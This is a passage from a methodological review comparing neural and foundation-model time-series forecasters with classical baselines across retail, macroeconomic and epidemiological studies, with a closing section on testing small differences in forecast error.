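In *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) compared N-HiTS with the same classical methods, except Croston's, on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. They trained one N-HiTS network per dataset with default settings and fitted the classical methods to each series automatically. Every method forecast the end of each series once. N-HiTS had the lowest average sMAPE overall and at each frequency, but its lead depended on the conditions.

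| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| First step of the forecast | N-HiTS about level with Theta and ETS |
| Last step of the forecast | N-HiTS ahead of every classical method |
| Series counted one by one | N-HiTS beats Theta on about half |
| Hardest 5% of series | N-HiTS ahead, but by much less |
| Anomalous observations | ETS ahead of N-HiTS |

The better results at longer horizons match the pattern in the 2022 re-run of M3. N-HiTS can beat Theta on only half the series and still have a lower average error if it wins by more than it loses. Suppose N-HiTS has an error of 10% on each of two series, and Theta has 9% on one and 14% on the other. Each method wins once, but N-HiTS averages 10% and Theta averages 11.5%.

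The last two rows of the table are harder to use. The hardest series are those on which the seasonal naive rule had the largest errors, and an anomaly is a value outside that rule's 99% prediction interval. A forecaster can identify either only after the event, too late to switch from N-HiTS to ETS. Selecting surprising outcomes also favours methods that make extreme forecasts, even if those forecasts are usually wrong.

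About 96% of the series come from M4, so the pooled results mostly reflect performance on M4. The two studies also share authors and data, so their agreement on N-HiTS and ETS is not independent confirmation.

### Falling prices of used phones and laptops

*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the prices of 357 products, mostly phones and laptops, from daily listings on Polish websites. The baselines were the naive rule, Theta, and ARIMA and ETS models selected by Akaike's information criterion. The researchers trained seven types of network on all the products together and tried 75 combinations of settings for each type in each validation split.

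The table shows the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over every day up to the horizon.

| Days ahead | N-BEATS | N-HiTS | PatchTST | Best of ARIMA, ETS and Theta | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 3.33 | 3.35 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| 90 | 4.90 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| 180 | 6.78 | 6.75 | 9.41 | 8.99 | 9.42 |
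| 365 | 8.51 | 17.58 | 17.89 | 14.94 | 17.51 |

The near-tie at short horizons arises partly because the researchers replaced each day's price with the average of the latest 30 days. Averages for consecutive days share 29 of their 30 prices, so repeating the last value is bound to do well. After a month the averages no longer overlap, and the networks begin to outperform the baseline.

The neural advantage grew at longer horizons, although Buczyński and colleagues had expected it to shrink. At one year, N-BEATS's error was 43% lower than Theta's, which they summarize as an improvement from deep learning. However, this result supports only N-BEATS on these data and not neural networks in general, because the other six networks all did worse than Theta, and N-HiTS did slightly worse than the naive rule.

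The paper attributes the success of N-BEATS to its chain of blocks but does not test this explanation, which fits the paper's own results poorly. N-HiTS has the same kind of chain, and the best N-BEATS settings listed for the one-year horizon have only one block, so there is no chain.

A simpler possibility is that N-BEATS learned how quickly used electronics lose value. For forecasts exactly one year ahead, the naive rule's error was 29.9%, the same as if every price had fallen by 23%. N-BEATS could learn a typical fall from hundreds of products, while ARIMA, ETS and Theta are normally fitted to one product at a time, and Theta also halves the slope it estimates. Buczyński and colleagues did not include a rule that lowered every price by the average past decline, which would have tested this.

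The one-year test is also small and poorly defined. The stated test period starts on 1 July 2024, but the data end nine months later, so any complete one-year forecast must start by the end of March 2024. According to the paper, the final models were trained on data up to 30 June. If so, their training data included three months of the outcomes they were tested on. Training only on data before each test window, as the paper describes elsewhere, would avoid this. Even then, the one-year forecasts start about a month apart and mostly cover the same year.

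### Macroeconomic series

Economists have classical methods that learn from many series at once, so their comparisons are less one-sided. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025) tested five foundation models on 120 monthly US series from FRED-MD. The forecasts ran 1 to 12 months ahead from successive origins, and the main test period was 1985 to 2019.

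The simplest baseline was an AR(1) model, which forecasts a series from its latest value. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) uses the past values of every series to forecast each one, and pulls most of its weights towards simple default values to avoid fitting noise. The factor model condenses the common movement of all the series into one index and adds it to an autoregression. The comparison also included regression trees. The researchers re-estimated the econometric models as new data arrived but used the foundation models zero-shot.

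The table shows each model's root mean squared error divided by that of AR(1), so a value below 1 is better than AR(1).

| Model | Median series, 1 month | Worst series, 1 month | Median series, 12 months | Worst series, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.10 | 0.999 | 1.13 |
| BVAR | 0.983 | 1.16 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Moirai, large | 0.999 | 1.44 | 1.001 | 1.32 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.48 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
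| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 7.27 | 1.009 | 2.43 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.53 | 1.063 | 1.52 |

On a typical series, the best foundation models were about as accurate as the econometric ones, but their worst results were much worse. They may also have benefited from leakage, since Moirai, Lag-Llama and a third model had trained on data that included much of FRED-MD. When forecasting housing starts a year ahead, TimesFM had about half the error of AR(1), largely because it predicted the slump around 2007 almost perfectly. Carriero and colleagues point out that its training data covered that recession.

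Electronics prices and FRED-MD both consist of many related series. In the electronics study, only the networks learned from all the series, and one network won by a wide margin. In the macroeconomic study, the BVAR and the factor model also learned from all the series, and no foundation model had a clear lead. This is not a controlled test, because the two domains differ in many other ways, but it suggests that access to related series matters as much as the type of model.

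The results also depended on persistence, meaning how closely each value follows the previous one. The foundation models did relatively well on series with low or moderate persistence, but the factor model still beat them. On highly persistent series, such as some interest-rate gaps, their accuracy varied widely and the BVAR did best. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the BVAR benefits from trends that several series share, but they did not test this separately.

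Fine-tuning the 2024 models Moirai and TimesFM on FRED-MD improved them only slightly, if at all. Newer models do not necessarily do better, since TimesFM-3 did not beat AutoARIMA on FRED-MD data from 2025 and 2026.

### One economic variable and one simple baseline

The Bank for International Settlements created BISTRO by fine-tuning Moirai on the bank's own macroeconomic data, and *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a foundation model for macroeconomic forecasting. An article in the bank's quarterly review, *BISTRO* (2026), compares BISTRO's inflation forecasts for many countries only with those of AR(1) and the original Moirai. For the United States, BISTRO beat both at 3, 6 and 12 months, but not at one month. In advanced economies outside the United States and the euro area, it performed about as well as AR(1).

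Inflation may be a favourable choice for this kind of model. BISTRO forecasts the consumer price index, whereas Carriero and colleagues tested a different measure, the American price index for personal consumption expenditures. On that index, Moirai's error at 12 months was 18% lower than AR(1)'s, while the BVAR's and the factor model's were both 10% lower. Moirai would look better in a test on that index alone than it does across the full set of series.

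AR(1) is also a weak baseline for the annual inflation rate. Suppose prices jumped by 2% in one month almost a year ago. Next month that jump will drop out of the annual rate, which will fall by about two percentage points if nothing else changes. An AR(1) model fitted to the annual rate uses only the latest figure, so it cannot anticipate the drop, whereas BISTRO can because it uses 240 months of history. An ARIMA model with a 12-month term could also use this information, so it would have been a better comparator.

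The test periods were 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which the developers left out of training. But the training data ran to 2022, so for the first three periods BISTRO had been trained on later years, while AR(1) had not. Only the 2023–24 test resembles real forecasting, and in that period BISTRO made large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The article's most striking example, the inflation surge of 2021, was in the training data, as *BISTRO* acknowledges in a footnote.

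### Influenza, other infections and the use of covariates

Disease surveillance data often have a strong yearly cycle, but its timing and size vary, and the pandemic disrupted it. A baseline can fail when the past pattern no longer holds.

*Integrating distributed lag non-linear models and deep learning reveals meteorological drivers* covers six years of influenza tests in a subtropical region. A tuned LSTM forecast the share of positive tests much better than ARIMA with covariates, which missed the huge rebound of influenza A in 2023 and predicted influenza B in periods without cases. The researchers plausibly attribute these errors to ARIMA's linear response to its covariates, but a single unusual rebound is weak evidence about ordinary influenza seasons. The study also includes gradient-boosted trees with the same covariates, a good way to check whether the gain comes from the recurrent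 network or from non-linearity in general.

The forecast horizon also affected the ranking on weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease in South Korea, Singapore and the Chinese city of Chongqing. In *A comparative study of time series foundation models*, ARIMA and Moirai were about equally accurate one week ahead. Five weeks ahead, with 100 weeks of history, a version of TimesFM was the most accurate in all three places. The researchers credit its large and varied training data, but they did not test this by changing the data. The short history may also have contributed to this result, because 100 weeks is less than two years, too little for a seasonal ARIMA model to learn a yearly pattern reliably.

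Baselines can also differ in how often they are refitted. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China*, which forecasts up to 14 days ahead, refits ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA at every forecast origin but refits Prophet only when its errors start to drift or after a maximum interval. This puts Prophet at a disadvantage. The study handles covariates more fairly. It tests models with no external data, with prescription rates alone and with several sources, and it lags these inputs by 14 days so that a forecaster would already know them.

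Epidemiologists also have specialised models, which are a harder test than ARIMA. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares its model with these and with the ensembles, or combined forecasts, that health agencies use. It calls the model's short-term forecasts of influenza-like illness competitive, even though the model used only past case numbers. It recommends adding the model to existing ensembles, not using it to replace the specialised models.

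Covariates can help classical methods greatly when histories are short. In *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*, Andersson and Persson (2025) forecast a manufacturer's monthly orders for commercial vehicles up to a year ahead. LightGBM and AutoARIMA, both with covariates, had the lowest average errors, ahead of five recent neural networks.

### Testing small differences

A gap of a few per cent between two methods' average errors may be due to chance, and the averages alone are not enough to tell. Series that are hard to forecast with one method are usually hard with the other, so a test should compare the two methods' errors on each series or date, which removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

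Suppose two methods have average errors of 10.0 and 10.4 on the same 100 independent series, and each method's errors have a standard deviation of 5. If a test ignores the pairing, the gap of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.71 and could easily be chance. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.95, the paired differences have a standard deviation of only 1.58. The gap is then 2.5 times its standard error of 0.16, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

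For forecasts made at successive dates, economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference in squared error at each date, $d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2$, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for correlation between nearby dates. For example, 12-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months, so they are not independent evidence.

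Carriero and colleagues ran this test on 19 series. One month ahead, the BVAR was significantly better than AR(1) on nine of them at the 10% level, the factor model on seven, TimesFM on six and Moirai on four. With 19 tests at that level, chance alone would produce about two significant differences. Each test compares a model only with AR(1), so the counts do not show that the BVAR was significantly better than TimesFM.

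A statistically insignificant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. On factory capacity use, TimesFM's error was 48% larger than AR(1)'s, yet the difference was not significant. A few extremely bad forecasts could explain this, since they raise both the average difference and its standard error. A test on ranks limits their influence by counting only which method did better each time. But it ignores the size of the errors, which matters if one very bad forecast can do serious harm.

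Related series reduce the amount of evidence too. If the paired differences on $n$ series have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent series. For the 357 electronics products, a correlation of just 0.1 would leave the equivalent of about ten. Buczyński and colleagues do report significance tests, but these compare each network's final settings with the average of its other settings, not N-BEATS with Theta.

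In very large collections, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter in most uses. For example, if the paired differences in sMAPE across 99,140 independent series had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average gap of only 0.1 points would be significant. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore also count two methods as equal on a series when their errors differ by less than 5%. N-HiTS remained competitive with every classical method under this rule, but each classical method still beat it by more than 5% on a considerable share of the series.

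None of these tests varies the test period. In the electronics study, the naive rule's error exactly 30 days ahead was 5.8% in one evaluation and 7.25% in another. The rule has nothing to train, so the difference must come from the test data. That difference of 1.45 percentage points is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the naive rule and N-BEATS (5.2%) in the first evaluation.
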